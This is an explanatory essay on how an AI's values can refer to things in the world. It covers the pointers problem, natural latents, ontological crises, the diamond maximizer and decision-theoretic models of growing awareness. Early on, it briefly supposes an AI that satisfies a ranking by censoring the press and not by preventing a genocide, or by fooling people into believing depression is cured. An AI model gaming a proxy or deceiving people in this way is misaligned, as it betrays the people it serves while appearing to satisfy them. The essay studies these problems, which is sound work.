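One commenter thought donations would show how much people care, since someone who gives $100 to a clean-water charity in Africa presumably cares more about that than about AIDS in Pakistan. Another replied that people often don't act on their values, and that one act fits many descriptions. This commenter borrowed an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention*, in which a man walks into a room and kisses his girlfriend, who is also the tallest woman there. The kiss alone doesn't show whether he meant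 to kiss his girlfriend or the tallest woman in the room. A harsher objection was that rich people give so little to the poor that they can't value strangers' happiness much at all. Their giving may be good evidence of how much they value the happiness of strangers whom money can reach, but it isn't evidence of how much anyone values the happiness of people who died centuries ago.

Wentworth's post opens with a different case. An AI system shows you pictures from various possible worlds and asks you to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. If none of the pictures shows it, you rank this world the same as a similar one where everybody is safe. If one picture shows a mass grave, probably in a photograph of a news broadcast, you rank that world low. The system could conclude that you object to mass graves in the news, in which case censoring the press would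 work as well as preventing the genocide. Here the victims exist and you know what a genocide is, but you misjudge the world when the pictures leave the genocide out.

Asking you to rank the system's actions instead of pictures wouldn't fix this. Wentworth points out that you can't predict all of an action's consequences, and that some actions may not fit into your model of the world at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fit into a premodern thinker's.

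Somebody who values the happiness of ghosts wants them to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. This person can estimate how happy the ghosts are (they were noisy last night, so they are probably upset) and can discuss the concept with other believers. But there are presumably no ghosts, so the concept doesn't refer to anything.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, adds a case in which the concept itself may be wrong. People talk about depression as if it were a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce each other. Linking five symptoms directly to one another takes ten links, while linking each to one hidden cause takes only five. A mind with limited capacity therefore has a reason to posit the hidden cause whether or not it exists, and may then come to care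 about it.

| Case | Estimate | Referent | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| people you will never meet | never made | exists | adequate |
| a genocide missing from the pictures | wrong | exists | adequate |
| ghosts | possible | missing | usable, but true of nothing |
| depression | possible | perhaps a group of linked symptoms | may misdescribe them as one thing |

Demski thinks people who discuss the pointers problem often have different problems in mind. One is that humans lack the processing power to evaluate their own values, as with the pictures. Another is that behaviour doesn't determine values, as with the strangers. He thinks Wentworth is mainly writing about a third, which he calls *ontology mismatch*. A helper whose model is better than yours may have no variable for the thing you care about. For example, a helper that understood every link between the symptoms of depression, but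 had no variable for depression itself, couldn't simply adopt the goal of eliminating it. It also shouldn't settle for convincing people that depression had been cured.

### Whether "actually being satisfied" is a type error

Wentworth writes that people define their values in terms of their world-models, and that it is "a type error" to talk about those values "actually being satisfied".

In programming, a type error occurs when a function receives the wrong kind of input, such as a word instead of a number. If u : X → ℝ takes modelled states like "the guest is happy", then u(w) is undefined when w is an arrangement of particles, so the claim is correct about u on its own. But programmers routinely fix type errors by converting the input. Let W be the set of ways the physical world could be, and suppose a function g : W → X maps each one to the modelled state it amounts to. Then u(g(w))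 is a number, and the combined function has the signature W → ℝ. The cook's desire is satisfied in w if the guest is happy in g(w).

Finding g is the pointers problem, so Wentworth evidently thinks the error can sometimes be corrected. He doesn't expect ghosts to correspond to anything in the world. He is more hopeful about trees, because even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree yields information about others. He also acknowledges that his account of the hidden genocide assumes a solution to the pointers problem. Your ranking of the pictures can be mistaken only if u(X) has a real value that differs from your estimate.

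A stronger claim is that g never exists, because latent variables are only bookkeeping. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who came close to this claim in 1984. Everitt was discussing factor analysis, which uses a few hidden factors to explain correlations between measurements such as test scores. He complained that researchers name these factors and then treat them as real, when a latent variable "will never be anything beyond what has been specified in the model". If verbal ability is whatever certain tests have in common, the term is shorthand for correlations between the scores.

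Correlations between scores are facts about the people who took the tests, so on Everitt's reading "verbal ability" still refers to something in the world, though something modest. This reading is a bigger problem for a parent who wants a child to have some inner gift beyond the scores, since nothing in the model picks out such a gift. Everitt did allow that a scientist might be willing to assume that latent variables correspond to the constructs of a theory.

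The opposing view is that a model lets a desire refer to something but isn't itself what is desired. Someone who addresses a letter wants it to reach a house, and the address is only the means. On this view, the cook's desire for the guest to be happy is satisfied if she is happy, whatever the cook believes. An example from Wentworth's review supports this. Suppose you pay somebody to etch your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removes the plaque at the last minute, you will never find out and your estimate will stay as high as it was, but you won't have got what you paid for.

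Some commenters doubted that people care about anything beyond their estimates. One argued that we want our friends to be really happy only because illusions tend not to last. If a friend revealed that she had been depressed for a year, you would be upset, and you want to spare your future self that. The plaque is a problem for this explanation because your future self will never learn the truth. Another thought that people are happy whenever their senses are successfully deceived. Even if that is true, being happy while deceived is different from wanting to be deceived, and the experience machine shows how hard it is to find out whether people want that.

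The signature of u allows a cook to care about either the guest's happiness or the cook's own estimate of it. A causal graph can have a variable for each, and u can take either one as its input.

Demski uses the same distinction to explain how you could trust somebody else's estimate of a latent variable over your own. He imagines a psychiatrist who recently won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might well think she is a better judge than you of how depressed somebody is. In your own model, her estimates are more closely correlated with the truth than yours. Demski suggests that an AI system should try to meet this standard rather than try to agree with your estimates, which it could do by fooling you.

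You can therefore distinguish the truth from an estimate of it within your own model. This considerably weakens the type-error claim, but it can't show that a variable refers to anything real. The model of someone who believes in ghosts can also contain the ghosts' true happiness, and a medium who judges it better than the believer does.

### When the referent is missing

If there are no ghosts, the part of u that depends on their happiness might be undefined or constant, or it might apply to some similar concept instead. Whether it is undefined or constant can depend on a detail of the formula that someone who believes in ghosts never had to settle. If u is the average happiness of all ghosts, it is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. If u is their total happiness, it is 0. If u is defined as 1 when every ghost is happy and 0 otherwise, it is 1, because no ghost is unhappy.

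Suppose a family cooks a monthly meal for the ghosts of its ancestors. Pleasing the ghosts adds 5 to the family's utility, getting the relatives together adds 2, and the cooking subtracts 3. Then the family learns that there are no ghosts.

| Ghost term | Hold the meal | Skip the meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| as before | 5 + 2 − 3 = 4 | 0 | hold it |
| undefined | undefined | undefined | none |
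| a constant, k | k + 2 − 3 = k − 1 | k | skip it |
| honouring the ancestors' memory, worth 4 | 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 | 0 | hold it |

An undefined term makes the whole sum undefined, even though the family has clear preferences about cooking and relatives. If the family compares the options only by what they change, it can leave out the ghost term, and the result is the same as if that term were constant.

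Several commenters were content with something like the constant. One wanted ghosts to be happy if they exist, and pointed out that a person can want this without believing in them. Another thought that people who try to please ghosts, and any AI system that helps them, will waste some time and energy but do no other harm.

Demski agrees that the original case is harmless, and makes it harder in stages. Suppose almost everyone you know tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is how you justify being honest, working hard and not murdering your relatives. Discovering there are no ghosts would now matter a great deal. But your existing beliefs might still determine how you would react, and anyone who wanted to help you could then rely on that reaction. Demski therefore adds that you wouldn't know what to do with yourself, and wouldn't trust your own reaction.

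You might keep your values and drop only the ghost-based explanation for them. You might drop every value you had justified by ghosts, which would leave you with pleasure, beauty and dancing but not much interest in truth or family. Or you might try to work out which values you would have held without believing in ghosts. Demski thinks you would need philosophical help to decide. You couldn't use your old utility function to choose among these options if it ranked only states with ghosts in them.

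A commenter replied that one can contrive such a mind, but that most of a real person's motives don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family. This seems right for most believers in ghosts. It would be less reassuring if the faulty concept were "person" or "happy", because far more of what we want depends on those. Another commenter suggested that people who light incense for ghosts may also like incense or want to fit in, so a nearby concept may already be part of what they value.

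A reviewer of Wentworth's post proposes a way to keep the utility function defined while a person learns. The function is defined on a simple, permanent model with states such as "happy" and "unhappy", and the model doesn't specify what causes them. The person also has many hypotheses about the world, each with a map from its own detailed states to the simple ones. One hypothesis might explain the guest's happiness by brain chemistry and another by an immortal soul, but u applies to both.

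In effect, every hypothesis comes with its own g. The drawback is that the person can consider only hypotheses that fit the simple model. If every state in that model includes ghosts, the person can never conclude that ghosts don't exist. The reviewer also leaves open what the person could learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations.

### Natural latents

These proposals assume that somebody can match the variables of different models. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when such a match is guaranteed.

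Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to what they will observe, but Alice explains it with a latent variable Λ_A and Bob with a possibly different one, Λ_B. Each latent variable has to *mediate* between the observables, which means that for anyone who knows its value λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ)

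A latent variable is *redundant* if one can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. It is a *natural latent* if it both mediates and is redundant. The theorem is that Alice can be certain her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

In an example from *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, one artist draws random green and purple lines, then sends a copy without the purple lines to a second artist, who adds new purple lines at random. The green lines are a natural latent because anyone can see them in either picture and they are the only thing that connects the two.

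Suppose Alice tracks only the green lines, while Bob remembers the whole first picture. Bob's variable also mediates, and he can work out Alice's from it by ignoring the purple lines. Alice can't work out Bob's, because the green lines don't determine the purple ones.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Any information the two pictures share must be in every variable that mediates between them, so Bob's variable must contain the green lines. In the other direction, Bob can use either picture as his latent variable. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her variable must be recoverable from each picture alone, which is the redundancy condition.

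Real cases usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. Temperature is nearly a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium, because any sizeable part of the gas gives almost the same reading and, given the temperature, parts far enough apart are almost independent. The theorem has an approximate version, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂, Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits.

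Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, heads or tails, as the first, so knowing the second batch leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The two batches are exactly independent given the coin's bias, so knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority.

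### Why a valued concept may fail

The cook could try this with the guest's happiness. Let X₁ be whether she smiles when she arrives and X₂ whether she smiles when she leaves, with the same probabilities as before. If each smile depends only on her happiness, happiness mediates between them. But it isn't redundant, because the cook starts with one bit of uncertainty about her happiness and a single look at her face leaves 0.70 bits on average. The theorem's bound is then 2 × 0.70 = 1.40 bits, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the cook's initial uncertainty.

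Grouping the observations helps, as Wentworth and Lorell recommend for rolls of a die. Suppose the guest visits forty times, the cook sees her face once per visit, and her happiness stays the same across visits. Each group of twenty visits then leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about her happiness, so her happiness is very nearly a natural latent.

However, this works only if the guest's happiness shows. If she acts so well that she smiles equally often whether or not she is happy, no number of visits will reveal the difference. Wentworth says that human values depend on such internal differences between things that look the same, such as a smile and a rictus grin.

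Depression may fail the other condition. If its symptoms directly reinforce each other, two of them will tend to occur together even among people who are equally depressed, so depression doesn't mediate between them. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) worries more broadly that concepts like love, humour and perhaps consciousness may be natural for human minds but much less so for minds built differently. The theorem doesn't exclude this, since it covers only variables that explain observations both agents agree on.

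Wentworth and Lorell don't claim to have solved the pointers problem. In their paper, agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Wentworth adds in *The Plan* that the theory shows what information has to be passed on, but much less about how to represent it. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes the work for relying on too few examples and connecting them too loosely to the mathematics.

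It is also unclear how often natural latents exist. In a weaker, *stochastic* kind, each of the three variables (the latent and the two observables) mediates between the other two. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, this kind is relatively easy to test for in data. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in 2025 that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, one of the stricter kind does too. One of its steps turned out to be invalid, and they published a new proof in August 2026. The translation theorem doesn't depend on either proof.

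A concept can even meet both conditions and refer to nothing. Suppose that on some nights a villager hears noises in the attic and finds food missing the next morning, and on other nights neither happens. The villager thinks a ghost is responsible, and a visitor thinks it is a mouse. "The ghost came" is a natural latent, because either sign is enough to infer it, so the theorem guarantees that it is a function of the visitor's variable. The function maps "the mouse came" to "the ghost came". The visitor can therefore predict every night on which the villager will believe the ghost came, and could encourage more of them by leaving out cheese. The villager wants the ghost to be happy, and the theorem can't determine whether leaving out cheese would achieve any of that.

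## What happens to the function when the model changes

Suppose the villager sees the mouse and adopts the visitor's model of the attic. No state of the new model contains a happy or unhappy ghost, so part of the villager's old utility function has nothing to apply to. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where "ontology" means an agent's model of its environment. The agent has to resolve the crisis before it can plan, because it can't tell which of the futures it now expects are good.

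De Blanc gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so its utility function takes the movement of atoms as input. The agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so it no longer has a rule for working out how good a state is. Human physicists made the same switch and still cared about temperature, so there must be some way to carry the goal over. They relied on judgement to do this, but an artificial agent would need a procedure.

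An agent that ranks only its observations avoids the crisis, because a new theory doesn't change what it can observe. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build the agent want it to change the room, and its observations are only a proxy for the room's state.

### An agent that wants diamonds

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of designing an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given as much computing power as it needs. Yudkowsky chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

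Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms and represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6. Its utility function counts the type 6 objects bonded to exactly four other type 6 objects. This gives a definite number for every state the agent can represent.

The agent then starts work in our universe and sees the results of quantum experiments. A person in its place would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. Arbital calls this adjustment *utility rebinding* and offers no formula for it. The agent can't make the adjustment because it has no hypotheses about nuclei. Its simplest explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. It would therefore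 try to maximise the diamond in the universe outside the simulation, though Arbital says it isn't obvious what actions it would take.

De Blanc's agent loses the inputs to its utility function when it accepts the new physics, whereas the diamond agent keeps its inputs only by believing in the giant computer.

Adding quantum hypotheses to the diamond agent wouldn't help unless somebody also translated its utility function. Suppose the agent gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999 and the giant computer 0.001, and assigns the same utility to every quantum universe because none of them contains an object of type 6. A plan that would turn a mountain into diamond in the quantum universes and do nothing in the other adds nothing to expected utility. A plan that would make one extra diamond outside the simulation adds 0.001, so the agent prefers it. As Arbital notes, an agent that is indifferent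 between all quantum universes behaves exactly like one that doesn't believe in them.

The same problem can arise without any new physics. An agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, after which "type 6" no longer stands for carbon. According to Arbital, this will probably happen long before an agent discovers anything about physics.

A commenter on the page thought that the example creates much of the difficulty, because it leads people to write a definition of diamond into a fixed model. If an agent had learned what a word refers to from its perceptions, it could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. Arbital considers something similar, a program that searches the agent's current model for whatever fits a description of diamond and runs again whenever the model changes. This is a good answer for ordinary diamonds, which fit the description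 under any physics. It is less help with borderline cases that nobody had in mind when writing the description.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc proposes keeping the old utility function and translating the new states into old ones. Let O₀ be the set of old states, O₁ the set of new states, and u : O₀ → ℝ the old utility function. If a function φ maps each new state s to an old one, then u(φ(s)) is a utility for s, and the combined function has the signature O₁ → ℝ. De Blanc lets φ be *stochastic*, so it can map a new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The new state's utility is then the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

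His method covers *finite state models*, which have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to its next state, and then the agent makes an observation. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each state. Another matrix, A, contains the probabilities of each observation in each state. The two models can have different states but must have the same actions and observations.

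De Blanc wants φ to depend only on this structure, not on the names of the states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if their structures are almost the same, φ should come close to a one-to-one match.

To find such a map, he uses a second one, ψ, that goes from old states to new. (He writes it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be an exact inverse.) One can then predict the result of an action in the new model by a detour. Translate the current state into the old model with φ, predict what happens there, and translate the answer back with ψ. If the maps are good, the answer will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same test works in the other direction, and a similar one compares what the two models expect the agent to observe. De Blanc chooses the φ and ψ that minimise the total error:

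Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

The sums run over the actions x, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when the two are the same.

### The corridor that turned out to be longer

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

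| New cell | Old cell it maps to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The middle cell has no counterpart in the old corridor, so φ divides it almost equally between the two old interior cells. φ maps the new right end to the old one, so the agent still wants to stand there, as most people would expect.

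Dividing the middle cell made no difference because both old interior cells were worth 0, but it would matter for other goals. Suppose the old utilities were 4 for the left end, 0 for the second cell and 10 for the third. The new middle cell would be worth about 5, so the agent would prefer it to the left end. If the left end were worth 6 instead, the old ranking would be the same, but the agent would prefer the left end to the new middle cell. An agent with only ordinal utilities therefore couldn't use a stochastic φ, because the averages depend on more than the order of the utilities.

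In this one small example, de Blanc's program started from random maps and kept making small changes as long as they reduced the error. It reached several different answers, and the table shows the best of ten runs. He says the method has an "ad-hoc character" and takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, models with steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors have changed. The agent with the thermostat would probably have all of these problems except changed sensors, so the method doesn't yet settle the case that opens his paper.

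De Blanc suggests that in practice the programmer would specify utilities for one model that people can understand, and a computer would translate them to every other model before anyone switched the agent on. The agent would then never face a crisis. But this works only for models the programmer included, and a real change in physics may well produce one nobody had thought of.

### What the map can't see

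De Blanc mentions another answer to the corridor problem, which he thinks stretches plausibility. Since the corridor is longer than expected, perhaps the agent should stand one cell short of the right end. This would be right for an agent that had always wanted to stand three steps from the left end, say because there is a warm pipe behind the wall there. In the four-cell model, that agent would have the same utility function as the original agent, with 1 for the fourth cell and 0 elsewhere. The old function therefore doesn't determine which new cell the agent should prefer. The map φ gives both agents the right end, because an agent can see when it is at an end and φ has to preserve what it sees.

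A more serious problem arises when two old states lead to the same predictions but have different values. Suppose the cook's old model of a guest has two states, "happy", worth 1, and "hiding her misery", worth 0. The guest smiles in both and never moves from one to the other. The cook then adopts a model based on brain activity. It also has two permanent states, pattern 1 and pattern 2, and the guest smiles in both.

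One map takes pattern 1 to "happy" and pattern 2 to "hiding her misery", and another does the reverse. Both reproduce every prediction, so each has a total error of zero, but one of them gives the guest's misery a utility of 1. Calling one of the patterns "contentment" wouldn't help, since φ doesn't depend on the names of the states. A search from random starting points could end at either map.

If the new model instead had a single state in which the guest smiles, the map with the least error would divide it equally between "happy" and "hiding her misery". The new state would be worth 0.5, even if the cook had given a probability of 0.75 to her being happy, because De Blanc's formula gives every old state the same weight, however likely the agent thought it was.

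Neither result rules out a better formula, such as one that weights the states by their probabilities. But no formula based only on predictions can match up states that differ only in value, so the agent would need other evidence about which pattern is which.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Decision theorists have mostly studied a milder change, in which an agent learns about something it had never considered. The usual rule for updating probabilities lets an agent rule out possibilities and raise the probabilities of the rest in proportion, but not add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proves a theorem about agents that do the opposite, adding new possibilities and lowering the probabilities of the old ones in proportion.

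Suppose the cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8 and rotten with probability 0.2, and then learns that some of the eggs in the box may be hard-boiled. If the cook gives "boiled" a probability of 0.1, the other two fall to 0.72 and 0.18, still in a ratio of 4 to 1. If the cook later learns that the egg isn't boiled, ordinary updating restores 0.8 and 0.2.

The ratio stays the same because an axiom requires the agent to keep its earlier ranking of any two acts whose results match in every newly discovered state. For example, suppose a cook is indifferent between a bet that gives a prize worth 1 if the egg is good and a bet that gives a prize worth 4 if it is rotten. If the egg is boiled, the cook gets nothing from either bet. The cook must therefore remain indifferent, which is possible only if "good" is still four times as probable as "rotten".

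This treats the discovery as no evidence about the old possibilities, which isn't always reasonable. A cook who reflects that people often boil eggs to use them up might conclude that the whole box is old, and the probability of "rotten" should then rise relative to that of "good". The theorem describes only the effect of the discovery apart from such evidence.

A second axiom requires the agent to rank lotteries over the old outcomes as it always did. The new utility function is therefore an *extension* of the old one, so the six breakfasts can keep their numbers and the boiled-egg omelette gets a number of its own. The effect on utilities depends on what the agent has discovered:

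| Discovery | Example from Karni and Vierø | Effect on the utility function |
|---|---|---|
| A new outcome | Europeans learn that sex can lead to syphilis | needs a value for the new outcome |
| A new act | traders invent options, which lead to gains and losses of a familiar kind | none |
| A new link between an act and an outcome | doctors learn that bowls of water under hospital beds help to spread yellow fever | none |

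(The bowls were there to keep ants out of the beds, and mosquitoes bred in them.)

The theorem determines neither the 0.1 for "boiled" nor the utility of a boiled-egg omelette. Karni and Vierø answer the complaint about probabilities by saying that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where an agent's first probabilities come from either. Savage derived them from preferences among acts, and one can derive the new probabilities from preferences among the new acts. This is a fair reply for an observer who wants to describe the cook, but it is less useful to a cook who doesn't yet know whether a boiled-egg omelette is better than toast, because the method needs that preference.

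Their theory also assumes that every old outcome survives the discovery. When Europeans discovered syphilis, they didn't start to doubt that the illnesses they already knew about existed. In an ontological crisis, however, some of the old outcomes no longer exist in the agent's new model.

### When outcomes merge, split or disappear

Dietrich allows for more drastic changes. In his theory an agent can stop thinking of an outcome, merge two outcomes into one or split one in two. Instead of one utility function, it has a family of them, uᵢ : Xᵢ → ℝ, with one for each *context* i. A context is a situation in which the agent has a particular list of outcomes and states in mind. Dietrich adapts Savage's axioms to this setting and proves that they hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every context and follows three rules:

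- If an outcome is on both lists, its utility changes only as part of a positive affine transformation, the same for all the outcomes that the lists share.
- If an event is on both lists, its probability changes only in proportion, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every context.

Under the first rule, the utilities of having nothing, toast and an omelette could change from 0, 0.6 and 1 to 3, 9 and 13. They couldn't change to 0, 0.9 and 1, because toast would then have moved closer to the omelette.

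The first rule doesn't cover outcomes that are on only one of the lists. Dietrich gives the example of an agent in two contexts, where an all-knowing observer would distinguish four outcomes. In the first context, the agent merges two of them, recognises a third and has never thought of the fourth. In the second, its list covers all four but groups them differently, and an act that seemed to have two possible results now seems certain to have one.

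For example, the four outcomes might be an omelette with chives, a plain omelette, toast and porridge. At first, the cook distinguishes only "omelette" from "toast". Later, the cook distinguishes only "solid breakfast", which covers omelettes and toast, from "porridge". Having an omelette if the egg is good and toast otherwise used to be a gamble, but now it is a solid breakfast. No outcome is on both lists, so the old utilities don't constrain the new ones. The cook could love omelettes and toast and still rank porridge above a solid breakfast.

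When an outcome is split in two, the old utilities likewise don't determine the new ones. Suppose a cook who assigns 10 to a six-egg omelette learns that some eggs come from free-range hens and some from caged ones. The other breakfasts keep their utilities, apart from a possible change of scale. The two new kinds of six-egg omelette could be worth 10 and 10, 12 and 3, or 2 and 1. Jeffrey's averaging formula would exclude the last pair, because two numbers below 10 can't average 10, but Dietrich's axioms don't include that formula. They also allow a merged outcome to have a higher utility than either of its parts. Dietrich calls this a form of inconsistency over time, but explains that the agent no longer has the parts in mind when it evaluates the whole.

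He also proves that agents must sometimes revise the utilities of outcomes they have kept. In one of his examples, an agent always gives its worst outcome a utility of 1, the next worst 2, and so on. Suppose the outcomes, from worst to best, are A, B, C and D, and the agent thinks of only three at a time.

| Context | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| second | | 1 | 2 | 3 |
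| third | 1 | 2 | | 3 |

Any two of these contexts share only two outcomes and rank them in the same order, so they satisfy the first rule. But no single set of four utilities fits all three contexts, even if we can choose a new zero and unit for each. The first two contexts require the steps from A to B, B to C and C to D to be equal, which makes the step from B to D twice as large as the step from A to B. In the third context, those two steps are equal. The agent therefore needs a utility function that takes the context as an extra input.

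This result depends on the agent no longer considering C when it considers A and D together, which makes revision unavoidable. Revision is less of a worry if outcomes are only ever added or split, as we might expect when a science makes progress, because we can then set the scale at each step so that the surviving outcomes keep their utilities.

An agent in a crisis faces the harder question of which outcomes have survived. For Dietrich's outside observer, "diamond" survives the discovery of nuclei if it covers the same detailed possibilities as before. The agent making the discovery can't look up those possibilities. It has an old model with atoms and a new one with nuclei, and has to decide whether a diamond in the old model is still a diamond in the new one.

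### When new discoveries don't change a choice

An agent might not need to know what it has missed if the missing facts couldn't change its decision. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, look for conditions under which a choice that is best under a limited model is still part of the best plan when the agent becomes aware of everything relevant.

They divide outcomes into a part that the agent has considered, with utility v, and a part that it hasn't, with utility w. The first condition is that the utility of the whole has the form

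u = v + w + k · v · w = w + (1 + k · w) · v

where k is a constant and 1 + k · w is always positive. (A similar restriction applies to v.) The right-hand side shows why this works. Whatever happens in the unconsidered part multiplies v by a positive number and then adds something, and neither operation changes which value of v is higher. The second condition is that the uncertain events in the two parts are independent. If k is zero, the second condition isn't necessary.

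For example, a cook who has never thought about floods can still choose correctly between the bowl and the saucer, as long as floods have nothing to do with eggs and don't change how much washing up matters compared with a ruined omelette. But the cook may choose wrongly if they haven't considered allergies. If the guest is allergic to eggs, a six-egg omelette becomes worse than no omelette, and multiplying the utilities by a positive number can't reverse their order.

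Grant and Quiggin state both conditions from the viewpoint of someone who knows the full model. The cook can't check the conditions in advance because they concern things the cook hasn't thought of. Grant and Quiggin also assume that discoveries are separate from the old outcomes, as floods are separate from breakfast. This assumption doesn't hold for nuclei, which are part of carbon atoms.

### A domain that is meant to survive every discovery

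We could avoid translating utilities by defining them on something that appears in every possible theory. Observations meet this requirement, but they leave out most of what people care about. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* uses computations instead. Its utility function ranks facts about which computer programs the universe runs and what they output. In principle, a universe of classical atoms and a universe of quantum fields can both run a given program, so the agent can switch from one theory to the other and keep its utility function.

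In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy acknowledges that the theory has drawbacks. The agent has to replace ordinary expected utility with an *infra-Bayesian* version, which, roughly, uses the worst result across a set of probability distributions. Kosoy's main caveat is that the utility function also has to obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running an additional program can never make the world worse.

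If a person's mind is a program, the cook can prefer a happy guest to a miserable one, but can't prefer an empty chair to a miserable guest. If the empty chair is worth 0, the miserable guest must be worth at least 0, however much she suffers. Many people would reject this because they think some lives are so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. The restriction therefore excludes some preferences that real people have, regardless of which physics is true.

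A fixed domain also requires somebody to express the agent's goals in terms of that domain. That may be possible for happiness, if happiness depends on what a brain computes. But a diamond isn't obviously a computation, so the diamond agent would still have to find carbon, in a list of programs instead of a quantum field.

### Rescuing the utility function

People seldom have such a domain. When they learn something surprising about the world, they have to work out what to do with the values they already hold. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that other thing in the same way.

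Its main example is an imaginary species that values warmth for its own sake and wants the world to be warm, not just to feel warm. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some members of the species despair because the universe contains only moving particles, and nothing in it is fundamentally hot. According to Arbital, they are mistaken, because the scientists have only found out what warmth consists of. Warm water is still warm, just as a sock is still a sock after you notice that it consists of threads.

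According to Arbital, someone who says "there is really no such thing as heat" is stating a fact, that heat isn't a basic ingredient of the universe, and slipping in a value judgement, that only basic ingredients can matter.

This default is a value judgement, and Arbital doesn't claim to derive it from logic. A person who is still confused could end up valuing the motion of particles or not caring about warmth at all. Both outcomes are consistent, so consistency isn't a reason to prefer either. Arbital appeals instead to the person's intuitions, and suggests they ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had told them to panic about it. This seems a good argument about heat, because the old concept matches the new one so well. It doesn't help someone who has stopped believing in ghosts, because ghosts don't turn out to be made of anything.

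Stuart Armstrong starts from a similar difficulty. He thinks people hold many of their preferences in small mental models, in which they compare a few possibilities and leave out the rest of the world. In 2020 he coined the term *model splintering* for what happens when the concepts of one imperfect model break down in another. A preference is easy to extend to new cases that resemble the old ones. In other cases there may be several ways to extend it, and nothing in the small model favours any of them.

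Arbital also gives an example in which the species used to count the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as the same valuable thing, worth 10, and then learned that they have nothing physical in common.

| Method | Utilities of the fireplace's heat and the chili's heat |
|---|---|
| De Blanc's map, if φ takes both to the old state "warm" | 10 and 10 |
| Reverse Bayesianism | none, because it covers added outcomes and not split ones |
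| Dietrich's three rules | any two numbers |
| Jeffrey's averaging formula | any two with a weighted average of 10, such as 12 and 8 if they are equally likely |
| Arbital's default | 10 and 10, unless further thought gives a reason to change them |

De Blanc's map and Arbital's default give the same numbers, but φ cannot take account of further thought. A member of the species might decide that it had always wanted the heat of the fireplace and had praised chilis by mistake. Arbital allows for this but gives no procedure for deciding when such a change of mind is correct.

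Even the concept of a diamond can become ambiguous when the model changes. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. The two kinds form the same chemical bonds, so an agent that knew only about atoms would have counted both as carbon. Once it knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether a crystal of carbon-14 is a diamond. Arbital compares this to the question of how much to care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, then learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Two people could agree about every neuron in a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about whether the chimpanzee is a person in the sense that matters to them.

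If a translation involves choices like these, making them requires information. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the problem of where a computer would get this information if it learned to translate between models from people's answers to factual questions. If a correct translation requires an understanding of human values, it is hard to see how the computer could get that understanding from answers that contain only facts.

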